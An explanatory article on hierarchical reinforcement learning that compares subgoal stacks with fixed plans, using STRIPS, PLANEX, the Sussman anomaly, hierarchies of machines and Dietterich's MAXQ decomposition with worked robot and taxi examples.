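# Subgoal stacks and fixed plans in hierarchical reinforcement learning

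## What a subgoal stack is and how it differs from a list of steps

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act and breaks long tasks into shorter ones. A robot that has to collect a parcel may first need to open a door, and it may need a key to do that. The open door and the key in hand are subgoals, conditions that the agent tries to bring about because they serve a larger goal. Subgoals can nest. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Unlimited Recursive Subroutine Calls* (Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a person who wants something from a high shelf, needs a ladder to reach it, and has to go to the store room for the ladder.

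Agents differ in what they remember about their subgoals and how often they reconsider them. A planning agent fixes a sequence of steps before it acts, then follows it unchanged. An agent with a subgoal stack adds a subgoal to the stack when something blocks its progress, works on it, removes it when it is done, and resumes what it was doing. A third kind of agent chooses its best action anew at every step and uses subgoals only to help work out what each action is worth.

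### States, values and subtasks

The standard model underlying hierarchical reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a numerical reward for each such transition, and a distribution over starting states. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

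The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E stands for the average over chance, and the r's are the rewards in the order they arrive. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. (For tasks that are sure to end, γ can be 1.) The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows, so a learning program can use its estimate for the next state to correct its estimate for the current one, without waiting for the task to end. The same holds for action values, which give the total reward expected from taking a particular action in a particular state and following the policy afterwards.

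An ordinary Markov decision process only has room for actions that last one time step. Walking to a door takes several, and how many may depend on chance. The semi-Markov decision process allows for this by making the duration N of an action part of its outcome, along with the next state. In Dietterich's notation, where π(s) is the action that the policy picks, the value becomes

V(s) = Σ P(s′, N | s, π(s)) [R(s′, N | s, π(s)) + γᴺ V(s′)]

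with the sum running over all next states and durations. After a walk of four steps, γ⁴ multiplies the value of what follows. This is what lets a whole subtask stand in the model as if it were one action.

A subtask is the work of reaching a subgoal. It has its own policy and its own termination condition, a test for whether the subtask is over. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, describe a subtask for opening a door. The policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the termination condition is met when the door is open. A subtask can also end without reaching its subgoal. Their subtask for moving a robot arm, for example, ends if an unexpected event takes the arm outside the range its controller covers. Dietterich handles such cases with a "pseudo-reward", a local score that is usually zero for the endings the designer wanted and negative for the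 rest.

A stack is a last-in, first-out store, like a pile of plates. To push is to put an item on top, and to pop is to take the top one off. In a subgoal stack the items are unfinished subgoals, with the one that the agent is pursuing on top and the goals it serves below. Ichisugi and colleagues have about the shortest rule possible for running one. When their agent calls a subroutine for a new subgoal, it pushes the current subgoal onto the stack, and when it reaches the new one it pops the old one and takes it up again. (Their program holds the current subgoal beside the stack instead of on top of it, which changes nothing of substance.)

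### A robot, a locked door and a key

Suppose a robot must reach a parcel that lies behind a door. A corridor also leads to the parcel, the long way round.

| Route | Steps |
|---|---|
| Start to door | 4 |
| Door to parcel, through the doorway | 2 |
| Door to key, each way | 6 |
| Start to parcel, by the corridor | 10 |
| Door to parcel, by the corridor | 9 |

The door is locked with probability p, and the robot finds out only when it gets there. We can model this as a Markov decision process whose state consists of the robot's position, whether it holds the key, and what it has found out about the door. The only random transition is the first arrival at the door, which leads to a "locked" state with probability p and an "unlocked" state otherwise. Each step earns a reward of −1, with no discounting, so the value of a state is minus the expected number of steps remaining. Picking up the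 key and turning it in the lock take no steps. The corridor is the better choice when p is large enough that the corridor takes fewer steps on average, but the trace below does not depend on that threshold.

Here is what happens when the robot heads for the door and finds it locked.

| Event | Stack afterwards, top entry first | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|
| The robot receives its task | parcel reached | Chooses the route through the door |
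| It pushes a subgoal for the door | door open / parcel reached | Walks 4 steps to the door |
| It finds the door locked and pushes a subgoal for the key | key in hand / door open / parcel reached | Walks 6 steps to the key |
| It picks up the key and pops that subgoal | door open / parcel reached | Walks 6 steps back and turns the key |
| The door opens and it pops that subgoal | parcel reached | Walks 2 steps through the doorway |
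| It reaches the parcel and pops the last entry | empty | Stops |

If the door turns out to be unlocked, the robot never pushes the key subgoal, and the rest goes as before. When it does push that subgoal, it is six steps from the door by the time it pops it, rather than back where it left off. The robot can resume work on the door only because the policy for the door subtask gives an action in this state too.

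The robot could instead have a fixed list: walk 4 steps to the door, open it, walk 2 steps to the parcel. If the door is locked, the second item fails, and the third is impossible without it. No item involves a key. The list also doesn't record that opening the door was a means of reaching the parcel. Without that fact, the robot can't see that it could also reach the parcel through the corridor, 9 steps from where it stands.

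A list that takes the corridor route works whether or not the door is locked, and a designer who foresaw the lock could have added a branch for it. The robot could also discard the list and plan again, but it would then no longer be following a fixed plan, and it would need to keep its goal somewhere outside the list. When the obstacle is certain, a fixed order is enough to keep track of the task. *ASK in the Dark* (2026), for example, uses DoorKey, a grid-world test in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The prompt to the language model has a single field for the current subtask, which moves through those stages in order.

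*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) includes a hand-written "bot" that behaves much like the robot with the stack. It stands in for a human teacher in a grid of rooms, doors and coloured keys, where instructions leave out most of the practical details. In one example, the instruction involves a box, a grey key and an open door, but leaves out that a green door nearby needs a green key. The bot pushes subgoals onto its stack as they become necessary. To find an object it may have to explore, which may require opening a locked door. To open the door it may have to find a key, which can require more exploring and moving objects out of the way.

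### Next steps and purposes

A subgoal stack records what the current step is for, whereas a list of steps records what comes next. The difference is clearest partway through a task. When the robot is halfway to the key, its stack contains, from the top, three subgoals: have the key in hand, so that the door can be open, so that the parcel can be within reach. The stack doesn't include walking back, turning the key or taking the last two steps, because the subtasks' policies will produce those actions when they are needed. A well-informed list (fetch the key, return to the door, unlock it, walk through) includes all of those actions but doesn't record why the robot needs the key.

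The purpose matters when the world changes. Suppose somebody opens the door while the robot is on its way to the key. The entry "door open", right below the top of the stack, is now satisfied, so the robot has the information it needs to drop the errand. Whether it does so depends on the rule for popping. In Dietterich's execution loop, the agent checks the top entry for termination and goes further down only after popping it, so the robot would still fetch the key. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, define termination so that when a higher task ends, everything below it in the hierarchy ends too. Under their definition, the errand would end at once.

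A stack also affects what the agent does. Two robots may stand on the same square, both without the key and aware that the door is locked, and still walk in opposite directions because one is pursuing the key and the other is heading for the corridor. Dietterich therefore suggests treating the contents of the stack as part of the state. Ichisugi and colleagues do this for the current subgoal. Their agent's world resembles a building with one floor for each possible subgoal, where ordinary actions move the agent around its floor and calling a subroutine takes it to another. They also tried a version without a stack, in which the agent remembers only its original goal and returns to it whenever a subroutine ends, and they report that this works too. In that version, a robot that had just picked up the key would return to the goal "parcel reached" and have to work out again that the door comes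 first. It seems that an agent can sometimes do without the middle entries if it can reconstruct them.

A stack does not guarantee that each subgoal serves the one beneath it. The BabyAI bot begins by translating its instruction into subgoals and pushing them all onto the stack, with the first one to complete on top. If the instruction is to pick up a box and then go to a key, the stack holds two steps in order, and picking up the box does not help the bot reach the key. Only the subgoals that the bot pushes later, when something is in its way, serve the ones beneath them.

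Many systems use both, storing a list of remaining steps inside each stack entry. *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (Patra, Mason and colleagues, 2020) describes an acting program called RAE (Refinement Acting Engine). Each entry in its stack holds a task, the method chosen for it, a pointer to the current line of that method, and the set of methods that have already failed. A method is a small program whose lines can be actions or further tasks. The robot's bottom entry might read "reach the parcel; go by the door; line 1; no failures yet". The pointer keeps track of the robot's place in the method, and the order of the entries shows which larger task the current step serves.

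*ReCAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with a language model. The model writes an ordered list of subtasks and attempts only the first. If that subtask is too big to be a single action, the model writes a new list for it one level down. When the lower level finishes, successfully or not, the program puts the rest of the parent's list back into the model's context (the text it can read when producing its next output), and the model revises what remains. The lists can therefore change throughout, unlike a fixed plan.

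### Searching with a stack and acting with one

A program can push and pop subgoals while it searches for a plan, before acting, or while it acts. The bookkeeping may look identical, but a dead end in a search wastes only computing time, because the program can return to an earlier imagined state and try something else. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a problem solver that plans by searching for a sequence of operators that turns a model of the present world into one where the goal provably holds. If a robot meets the locked door during such a search, it can go back to the start and consider the 10-step corridor. But if it is already acting, it has walked 4 steps by the time it meets the door, and the corridor now open to it is the 9-step one from there.

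RAE's handling of failure reflects this difference. When a method fails, RAE records the failure and picks another method for the same task. If none is left, it moves to the entry below and looks for a different method there. In the example, it could give up on the door and take the corridor. Patra and colleagues stress that this "is not a backtracking procedure". RAE chooses among the methods that are applicable now, since the world may have changed since the earlier choice. They leave the searching to a separate planner, UPOM, which simulates the available methods many times and recommends one to RAE. *Acting and Planning with Hierarchical Operational Models on a Mobile Robot* (2025) divides the work in the same way and uses a hand-crafted model to supply the probabilities for the simulated actions.

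Ichisugi and colleagues instead run both activities through one loop and one stack. In "thought-mode", the agent pushes and pops subgoals as usual, but where it would have taken a physical action, the program moves the simulated state directly to the current subgoal, as though the subtask had already succeeded. It estimates the reward along the way from values learned in earlier experience. The agent can therefore combine short routes it already knows into a workable long one before it moves.

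*Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), describes planners that use subtasks to carry value estimates across long stretches of time but never execute those subtasks in the environment. At the locked door, a robot that chooses again at every step would compare the values of the key and the corridor from its current position, take one step, and compare again. It needs no stack because the state already includes its position, the key and the condition of the door. Liu and Jing call this Markov execution, and they call staying with a subtask until it terminates semi-Markov execution. Their analysis treats the end of a subtask and the agent's chance to choose again as separate events, whereas in semi-Markov execution the agent chooses again only when the subtask ends.

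## The case for settling the plan before acting

An agent with a fixed plan chooses all its actions before it moves. If every action has exactly one result in each state, and the agent knows these results and its starting state s₀, it can collect as much reward this way as it could by observing each state before acting. The best deterministic policy has only one possible run from s₀. The agent takes an action a₀, which leads to a state s₁, where it takes a₁, and so on. It can work out this run in advance and carry out the list a₀, a₁, a₂, … without observing anything, passing through the same states and collecting the same rewards. A policy that chooses at random can't do better than the best list, because its expected reward is an average over the rewards of such lists.

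The world must also not change on its own while the agent works. In *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) call plans that meet such conditions "simple", meaning linear sequences of actions with which a single robot achieves a single goal in a static environment.

The argument for a fixed plan soon fails when steps can fail by chance. If a plan has ten steps, each works with probability 0.8 independently of the others, and none may fail, the plan succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Suppose that a failed step changes nothing. An agent that notices failures and tries again then finishes after 12.5 actions on average. A fixed plan can include every step twice, which raises its chance of success to 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, but this takes 20 actions and only works if repeating a successful step does no harm.

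Only some kinds of chance matter. In the parcel example, the corridor takes 10 steps whether or not the door is locked, but a robot that takes it gives up the chance of a shorter trip. A robot that tries the door first needs 6 steps if it is unlocked, and 13 if it is locked and the robot has to fall back on the corridor. If the door is locked with probability p, the average is 6 + 7p steps, or 8.1 steps when p is 0.3.

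### A stack for finding the plan

STRIPS, the planner from the Stanford Research Institute, used a stack to find its plans. Fikes and Nilsson describe each operator, the planner's model of an action, by its preconditions and the statements it adds to or deletes from the model of the world. All other statements stay the same. At each point in the search, the program has a model of the world and a list of goals, with the current goal first and the main goal last. If it can't prove the current goal from the model, it picks an operator that would help prove it and puts that operator's preconditions at the front of the list. Once it can prove those preconditions, it applies the operator to the model, removes them from the list and turns to the next goal.

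*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch a box from the next room. Pushing the box through the doorway would achieve the goal, but the robot must first be in the same room as the box. That becomes a subgoal, which the robot can achieve by going through the doorway. The finished plan has two steps, going through the doorway and then pushing the box back, and the subgoal stack is used only to find them.

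### The Sussman anomaly

Working through goals one at a time can undo earlier work. Gerald Sussman found the standard example during his doctoral research. Block C sits on block A, and block B sits alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

| Move | Starting with "A on B" | Starting with "B on C" | Considering both goals together |
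|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C | C to the table |
| 2 | A onto B | B to the table | B onto C |
| 3 | A to the table | C to the table | A onto B |
| 4 | B onto C | A onto B | |
| 5 | A onto B | A to the table | |
| 6 | | B onto C | |
| 7 | | A onto B | |

If the agent starts with "A on B", it achieves that goal at move 2 but has to take A off again, because B can't move while A is on top of it. If it starts with "B on C", its first move buries A under two blocks. It has to undo that move to free A, and after putting A on B, it has to undo that move too.

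STRIPS can't find the three-move plan by the procedure above because it applies an operator as soon as it can prove the preconditions. Once C is off A, it puts A on B. The short plan requires delaying that operator until B is on C. A planner that considers both goals together can detect that putting A on B first would block B, and that C must come off A before B goes on C. It therefore switches from one goal to the other and back.

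This is a strong argument for looking ahead, especially for an agent that acts from a stack. If a move can't be undone (for example, because the blocks are glued), such an agent may never finish the tower.

### How a stored plan can bend

A plan can be settled in advance without the robot following it blindly. PLANEX, the program that carried out STRIPS plans on the institute's robot, decided after every action which step of the stored plan to run next. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, bases this on "kernels". The kernel of step i is a set of statements that, if true now, guarantee that the plan will succeed from step i onwards, provided the actions work as described. PLANEX computes the kernels backwards from the goal:

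Kᵢ = (what step i needs) ∪ (whatever in Kᵢ₊₁ step i does not add)

The last kernel, Kₙ₊₁, contains the statements that prove the goal. Fikes compares kernels to the assertions in Robert Floyd's method for proving programs correct. Each assertion states what must be true at a given point for the rest of the program to work.

The robot at the locked door has a four-step plan: fetch the key, return to the door, unlock it, and walk through to the parcel. If the robot can walk to the key or the door from anywhere it might be, the kernels are as follows.

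| Kernel | What must be true | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The robot has reached the parcel | Nothing |
| 4 | The robot is at the door and the door is open | Walk through |
| 3 | The robot is at the door with the key | Unlock, walk through |
| 2 | The robot has the key | Return, unlock, walk through |
| 1 | No condition | The whole plan |

PLANEX checks the kernels from the goal backwards, stops at the first one that is true, and runs the next step of the plan from that point. If the robot drops the key on its way back, only kernel 1 is true, and the robot fetches the key again. If somebody has opened the door by the time the robot returns, kernel 4 is true, and the robot skips the unlocking. But if somebody opens the door while the robot is still on its way to the key, the robot completes the errand anyway, because kernel 4 also requires it to be at the door and no later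 part of the stored plan starts from halfway to the key.

PLANEX stores the plan as a triangle table so that it can check the kernels without repeatedly proving the many statements they share. The table has a row for each step, a final row for the goal, a column for the conditions that were true at the start, and a column for each step that might have supplied a condition. The cell in row i and step j's column holds what step j adds and step i needs. Each kernel is a rectangle within the table, and PLANEX scans the cells in an order that never tests the same one twice in a pass. Like a subgoal stack, the table also records what each step is for.

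Fikes describes a run in which the robot has to push three boxes together. Its six-step plan relies on a world model that misplaces one box, omits another, and shows a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the omitted box, so PLANEX repeats the first step. When the robot finds two of the boxes already side by side, PLANEX skips the step for pushing them together. At the closed door no kernel is true, so PLANEX calls STRIPS with each kernel as a possible goal. STRIPS finds a five-step detour through two other doors that leads back to the last step of the old plan.

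This was a planned scenario, but Fikes and colleagues report a similar experiment with the real robot. They had replaced the specific rooms and doors in the plan with variables, so one stored plan covered a family of tasks. The robot was on its way through a second room to a third when it found a box blocking the door. PLANEX filled in the variables differently and rerouted the robot through a fourth room, without a new plan from STRIPS.

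A plan can therefore be more or less fixed. PLANEX keeps the types of step and their order, but chooses the next step, and sometimes the objects it involves, according to the state of the world. In effect, the stored plan becomes a small policy that covers only the states in which some kernel is true. Regression, which works backwards from a goal to such conditions, is still useful. A blog post with the same title as the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describes research for the 2026 AAAI conference that uses regression and variables to learn policies that beat the state of the art in planning.

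### Plans made of tasks

Hierarchical task networks, which appeared in planners such as NOAH in the 1970s, rely on a designer to specify how tasks break down. A primitive task is an action the agent can perform directly. A compound task can be broken down into smaller tasks in one or more ways, with constraints on their order. The planner replaces compound tasks with smaller ones until only primitive tasks remain, in an order that satisfies the constraints and in which each action is possible when the agent reaches it.

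For the three blocks, a designer could define "build the tower" as "clear the blocks, put B on C, put A on B". A planner with this breakdown would never run into the Sussman anomaly, because the designer has already solved the ordering problem. But the designer has to know the right breakdown. Task networks can also express problems that STRIPS can't, and are expressive enough that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists. Planners can avoid this by restricting the networks they accept.

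### Learning the plan tree

*DHP* (Discrete Hierarchical Planning; Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2025) replaces the designer with a learned policy. Given the current state and a goal state, the policy proposes a subgoal between them, which splits the task in two. It then splits each half the same way, producing a tree of smaller and smaller subtasks.

The program stops splitting a subtask once it is short enough for the worker, a low-level policy that picks the movements. To test this, the program simulates the worker for eight steps in a learned model of the world and checks whether it ends up close enough to the subgoal. This test gives a yes-or-no result, whereas many earlier methods estimate the distance between states. Sharma and colleagues argue that such estimates are hard to learn because they depend on how good the current policy is.

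A subtask that passes the test earns a reward of 1 and needs no further splitting. For any other node i in the tree, with children l and r, the return is

Gᵢ = min(Rₗ + γGₗ, Rᵣ + γGᵣ)

where R is a child's reward and G its own return, which is zero for a subtask that has passed. Because of the minimum, a plan is only as good as its worse half. If one split leaves two subtasks that both pass, the return is 1. If both halves need one more split, it is γ, and if some piece never passes, it is 0. The policy therefore learns to prefer shallow trees, which usually means splitting tasks roughly in half. It has no direct incentive to prefer a plan with five pieces to one with eight, since both need three levels of splits.

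During training, the program builds trees up to five levels deep. When the agent acts, it follows only the first branch. It splits the task, then the first half, then the first half of that, until it finds a subgoal the worker can reach. Sharma and colleagues call the result "a stack of subgoals", with the nearest on top. The agent rebuilds the branch throughout the task rather than keeping the stack and popping its entries. Every eight steps, the planning policy, which is fixed after training, gives the worker a new subgoal computed from the current state and the final goal.

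The main test is a maze of 25 connected rooms. The agent sees only images of its current position and its goal, and it has 400 steps to reach the goal. The results are averages over 100 runs.

| Method | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete Hierarchical Planning | 100% | 73.84 |
| LEXA, trained on estimated time to the goal | 90% | 70.34 |
| GCP, which samples many plans and picks the one with the shortest predicted distance | 82% | 158.06 |

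The gain over GCP is large, although Sharma and colleagues took GCP's figures from an earlier paper instead of running it themselves. LEXA, which has no hierarchy of subgoals, is a closer comparison. It took slightly fewer steps on average, so the tree's advantage is reliability, not shorter routes. Replacing the yes-or-no rewards with estimated distances made the agent worse. Agents trained on trees of depth 1 or 3 did about as well as the default. On a task in which simulated bodies had to reach a given pose, the method worked for the two-legged walker but had trouble with the four-legged one.

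These results support breaking a task down before acting, but they provide little evidence on whether an agent should stick to the breakdown, because the agent is never required to do so.

### What an early decision buys

The clearest practical benefit of a settled plan is that somebody can check it before the agent acts. By the time STRIPS returns a plan, it has proved that every step will be possible when its turn comes and that the last one will achieve the goal. The proof depends on the model being accurate, as the closed door in Fikes's example shows, but it can rule out a plan that would fail even if everything went as expected. A person can also inspect the plan and reject a step, whereas an agent that decides as it goes has no complete plan to inspect.

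A complete plan also shows which steps can run in parallel, which an agent that knows only its current subgoal can't work out. Fikes and colleagues give an abstract example with seven steps. Steps 1, 2 and 3 depend only on the starting conditions, step 4 needs step 1, step 5 needs step 2, step 6 needs step 5, and step 7 needs steps 3 and 6. With enough robots, and as long as no step undoes what another needs, the steps fit into four rounds: 1, 2 and 3 together, then 4 and 5, then 6, then 7.

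Finally, the agent has to plan only once. This mattered a great deal in 1972, when STRIPS took between 3 and 14 minutes to produce plans of four to seven steps. Fikes and colleagues dismiss replanning after every step as obviously requiring too much computation. STRIPS could also reuse stored plans as building blocks in later tasks, which cut the time for one problem from 14 minutes to under 5 and let it solve an eleven-step problem that it could not solve without them.

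Saving computation becomes a weaker reason to plan only once as planning requires less of it. Discrete Hierarchical Planning can plan a new branch every eight steps because the number of predictions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the plan's length. The saving still matters when each round of planning takes a lot of computation, as it can for agents that call a large language model.

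## The case for a stack: learned subtasks that call one another

STRIPS used its stack only while planning. In the late 1990s, reinforcement learning researchers began to use a stack while the agent acts, an idea they took from computer programs. When a program calls a subroutine, the computer pushes the caller's place onto a stack, runs the subroutine to its end, and returns to that place. If each subroutine is a policy that the agent learns from rewards, nobody has to write out the steps. A step that goes wrong also does less harm than in a fixed plan, because the subroutine picks its next action based on the agent's current state.

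### Programs with some choices left open

Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, let a programmer write part of a policy and leave the rest to be learned. The programmer writes a set of small machines with four kinds of internal state. An action state carries out an action in the world. A call state runs another machine as a subroutine, and a stop state returns control to the caller. A choice state offers several ways to continue, and the agent learns which is best.

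Their test was a maze of corridors and obstacles with about 3,600 states, in which a fifth of moves go in the wrong direction. The top machine chooses a direction and calls a second machine, which follows the corridor to the next intersection. When the second machine meets an obstacle, it chooses among four strategies (two back away from the obstacle and two follow a wall), and a third level of machines turns the strategy into moves. The agent learns only which direction to take and which strategy to use.

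The agent updates its estimates only when it reaches a new choice. Suppose it made choice a when the world was in state s and the machine in state m, and reached its next choice N steps later, with the world in s′ and the machine in m′. If r is the discounted reward it collected in between, the update is

Q([s, m], a) ← Q([s, m], a) + α [r + γᴺ V([s′, m′]) − Q([s, m], a)]

where V is the value of the best choice at the new point and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. This is Q-learning, a standard method that normally keeps one estimate for every state and action, applied only to the open choices. It took 270,000 iterations to reach a level that ordinary Q-learning reached after 9,000,000. As Parr and Russell acknowledge, the gain reflects the knowledge that the programmer put into the machines.

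In a deep hierarchy, one machine often calls another before anything in the world has changed. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions* (2017) uses such calls to make learning more efficient. A more basic limitation is that a machine with several callers counts as a separate machine for each one, so what the agent learns for one caller doesn't help the others.

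### Subtasks in MAXQ

Dietterich's method, MAXQ, lets callers share what the agent has learned. The programmer no longer writes machines, but defines each subtask i by three things:

- a termination predicate Tᵢ, which divides the states into those where the subtask can run and those where it is over;
- a set of children Aᵢ, the primitive actions and other subtasks that it may call;
- a pseudo-reward R̃ᵢ, the local score for how it ends. In Dietterich's experiments, bad endings carried a fixed penalty, such as −100.

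The agent learns the policy, which picks one of a subtask's children in each state. A subtask may not call itself, directly or through other subtasks. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) explains that this rule prevents infinite recursion.

Dietterich's main example has become a standard test. A taxi drives around a 5-by-5 grid with four marked locations, R, G, B and Y. A passenger waits at one of these locations and wants to go to one of them. The taxi can move north, south, east or west, pick up the passenger, or put the passenger down. Each action earns −1, a delivery earns a further 20, and trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place earns −10. The 25 taxi positions, 5 passenger positions (the four locations and the taxi) and 4 destinations make 500 states.

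| Subtask | Over when | May call |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The taxi has delivered the passenger | Get, Put |
| Get | The passenger is in the taxi | Navigate to the passenger's location, Pickup |
| Put | The passenger is not in the taxi | Navigate to the destination, Putdown |
| Navigate(t) | The taxi is at location t | North, South, East, West |

A subtask's list of children has no order, and the subtask can call the same child many times, so the list is not a plan. The taxi still can't try to deliver a passenger it hasn't collected, because Put terminates whenever the passenger is outside the taxi. The termination predicates thus enforce some of the ordering that a fixed plan would specify.

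### Running the stack

The agent starts with Root on the stack and repeats the following steps:

1. While the top entry is a subtask, use its policy to choose a child and push that child.
2. When the top entry is a primitive action, pop it and carry it out.
3. Check whether the new state ends any subtask on the stack. If so, find the one closest to Root and pop it, together with everything above it.
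4. Stop if the stack is empty.

Suppose the taxi is one square south of R, where the passenger is waiting to go to B. The best route takes one move to R and seven more to B.

| What the taxi does | Stack as it acts, top entry first | Subtasks that end | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves north | Navigate(R) / Get / Root | Navigate(R) | Get / Root |
| Picks up the passenger | Get / Root | Get | Root |
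| Makes seven moves to B | Navigate(B) / Put / Root | Navigate(B), after the last move | Put / Root |
| Puts down the passenger | Put / Root | Put and Root | Empty |

The third step comes from the journal version of Dietterich's paper. An earlier version tests only the top entry, so the robot in the parcel example would still fetch the key after somebody opened the door. Under the journal version's rule, the robot pops "door open" and the key errand as soon as it observes the open door, then returns to the goal of reaching the parcel.

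The agent's next action depends on the stack as well as the state, so its behaviour isn't Markov in the original problem. If the passenger changes destination on the way, a taxi with Navigate(B) on its stack keeps driving to B, whereas a taxi that starts afresh from the same state can head for the new destination. The behaviour is Markov only if the state includes the stack.

### Dividing up the value

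A value function for this agent would normally need an entry for every combination of state and stack. Dietterich avoids this by giving each subtask its own value function that doesn't depend on the subtasks below it on the stack. V(i, s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s until subtask i ends.

Suppose subtask i calls child a in state s, and a runs for N steps and ends in state s′. The rewards up to that point are the ones that a collects, so their expected total is V(a, s). The remaining rewards are the ones that i collects from s′ onwards, discounted by γᴺ. The value of calling a is therefore

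Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + Σ Pᵢ(s′, N | s, a) γᴺ V(i, s′)

where the sum runs over all possible end states and durations. Dietterich calls the second term the completion function, C(i, s, a). It is the reward the agent can expect for finishing i once a is done. This gives the MAXQ decomposition:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

If a is a primitive action, V(a, s) is its expected immediate reward. If a is a subtask, V(a, s) equals Q(a, s, b), where b is the child that a's policy picks, and the same equation splits Q(a, s, b) again. The program therefore needs to store only the completion values and the expected rewards of primitive actions.

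For the taxi one square from R, the full value is easy to check. The taxi needs ten actions and earns 20 for the delivery, so with no discounting the value is 20 − 10 = 10. The decomposition builds up this number from the bottom:

| Level | Value of the child | Completion value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | | | −1 |
| Navigate(R), calling North | −1 | 0, since the taxi will be at R | −1 |
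| Get, calling Navigate(R) | −1 | −1, for the pickup | −2 |
| Root, calling Get | −2 | 12, for the delivery less 8 actions | 10 |

As the taxi moves north, each of the three subtasks on the stack has its own completion value. This is the reward the agent still expects to receive while completing that subtask after the entry above it leaves the stack.

Adding the two terms also lets a subtask take account of the reward gained or lost while its children run. In feudal Q-learning, an earlier hierarchical method, each level chooses using only its own learned values, without reward estimates from the levels below. Dietterich reports that MAXQ performed better on feudal Q-learning's own test task.

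### Learning the values

The learning program, MAXQ-Q, follows the same calls and returns. After a primitive action, it moves its estimate of that action's reward towards the reward it received. When a child a returns control to subtask i, it updates the completion value. Without pseudo-rewards, the rule is

C(i, s, a) ← (1 − α) C(i, s, a) + α γᴺ V(i, s′)

where V(i, s′) is the largest value of V(a′, s′) + C(i, s′, a′) over the children a′. For example, suppose the estimate of C(Root, s, Get) is 0, the value of Root after the pickup is 12, and α is 0.25. With no discounting, the first update raises the estimate to 3 and the second to 5.25. To find V(i, s′), the program has to search every path from i down to the primitive actions, which can be expensive in a large hierarchy.

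Pseudo-rewards complicate this. A penalty of −100 for a bad ending can teach a subtask to avoid that ending, but it isn't a real loss, and it would distort the parent's choices if the program included it in the subtask's value. MAXQ-Q therefore keeps two completion functions. The inner one, C̃, includes the pseudo-reward, and the subtask uses it to choose among its children. The outer one, C, contains only real rewards, and the parent uses it to work out what the subtask is worth. Both updates assume that the subtask will next take the child that looks best according to the inner function, a*:

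C̃(i, s, a) ← (1 − α) C̃(i, s, a) + α γᴺ [R̃ᵢ(s′) + C̃(i, s′, a*) + V(a*, s′)]

C(i, s, a) ← (1 − α) C(i, s, a) + α γᴺ [C(i, s′, a*) + V(a*, s′)]

The program can learn more than one value from a single call. If Navigate(R) takes the taxi through five squares, a call from any later square would have led to the same place, because the policy depends only on the current state. The program therefore updates the parent's completion value for every square along the way.

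All levels learn at the same time. Root can start learning while Navigate's policy is still changing, provided that Navigate's policy eventually settles. Dietterich proves that MAXQ-Q converges with probability 1 to a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask's policy is the best for its own subgoal given the policies of the subtasks it calls. The overall policy may still not be the best that the hierarchy allows. The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action while choosing the best one more and more consistently, and the learning rates to shrink at a suitable pace. It also requires a fixed rule for breaking ties. Two routes out of a room may be equally short but use different doors, and if the subtask kept switching between them, its parent's learning problem would keep changing too.

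### Sharing subtasks and ignoring details

V(Navigate(R), s) is the same whether Get or Put called Navigate, so what the taxi learns about driving to R to collect passengers also helps it deliver them there. In Parr and Russell's method, the value of a choice depends on the caller because it includes all the reward received after the machine returns.

The same separation lets each subtask ignore parts of the state. The best way to drive to R doesn't depend on where the passenger is or wants to go. Ordinary Q-learning can't leave these facts out, because each of its values covers the rest of the task. In *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich gives five conditions under which a program can safely ignore such details, and proves that MAXQ-Q still converges when the conditions hold.

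Two conditions let the learner ignore irrelevant facts. Under the first, a subtask can ignore a fact that doesn't affect its rewards, when it ends, or how the facts it depends on change. Under the second, a primitive action can ignore any fact that doesn't affect its expected reward. For example, every move earns −1, so the learner needs to store only one number per direction.

The third condition covers subtasks that work like funnels. Wherever the taxi starts, it is at the passenger's location when Get ends. The value of finishing Root after Get therefore depends only on the passenger's starting point and destination, which gives 16 combinations instead of 500 states. This works only without discounting, because a discounted value would also depend on how long Get took.

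The last two conditions remove some values altogether. If a child is sure to complete its parent's goal, no reward remains after the child finishes, so the completion value is zero. And if a subtask can never run in some state, because it or one of its ancestors would already have ended, the program doesn't have to store values for it there. Together, they remove every completion value for Put under Root.

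For the taxi, the savings are as follows.

| Stored values | Without abstraction | With abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of primitive actions | 3,000 | 8 |
| Completion values in Navigate | 8,000 | 400 |
| Completion values in Get | 1,000 | 104 |
| Completion values in Put | 1,000 | 104 |
| Completion values in Root | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

Ordinary Q-learning needs 3,000 values, one for each of six actions in each of 500 states. The hierarchy alone needs more than four times as many, but adding abstraction reduces the number to about a fifth of what ordinary Q-learning needs.

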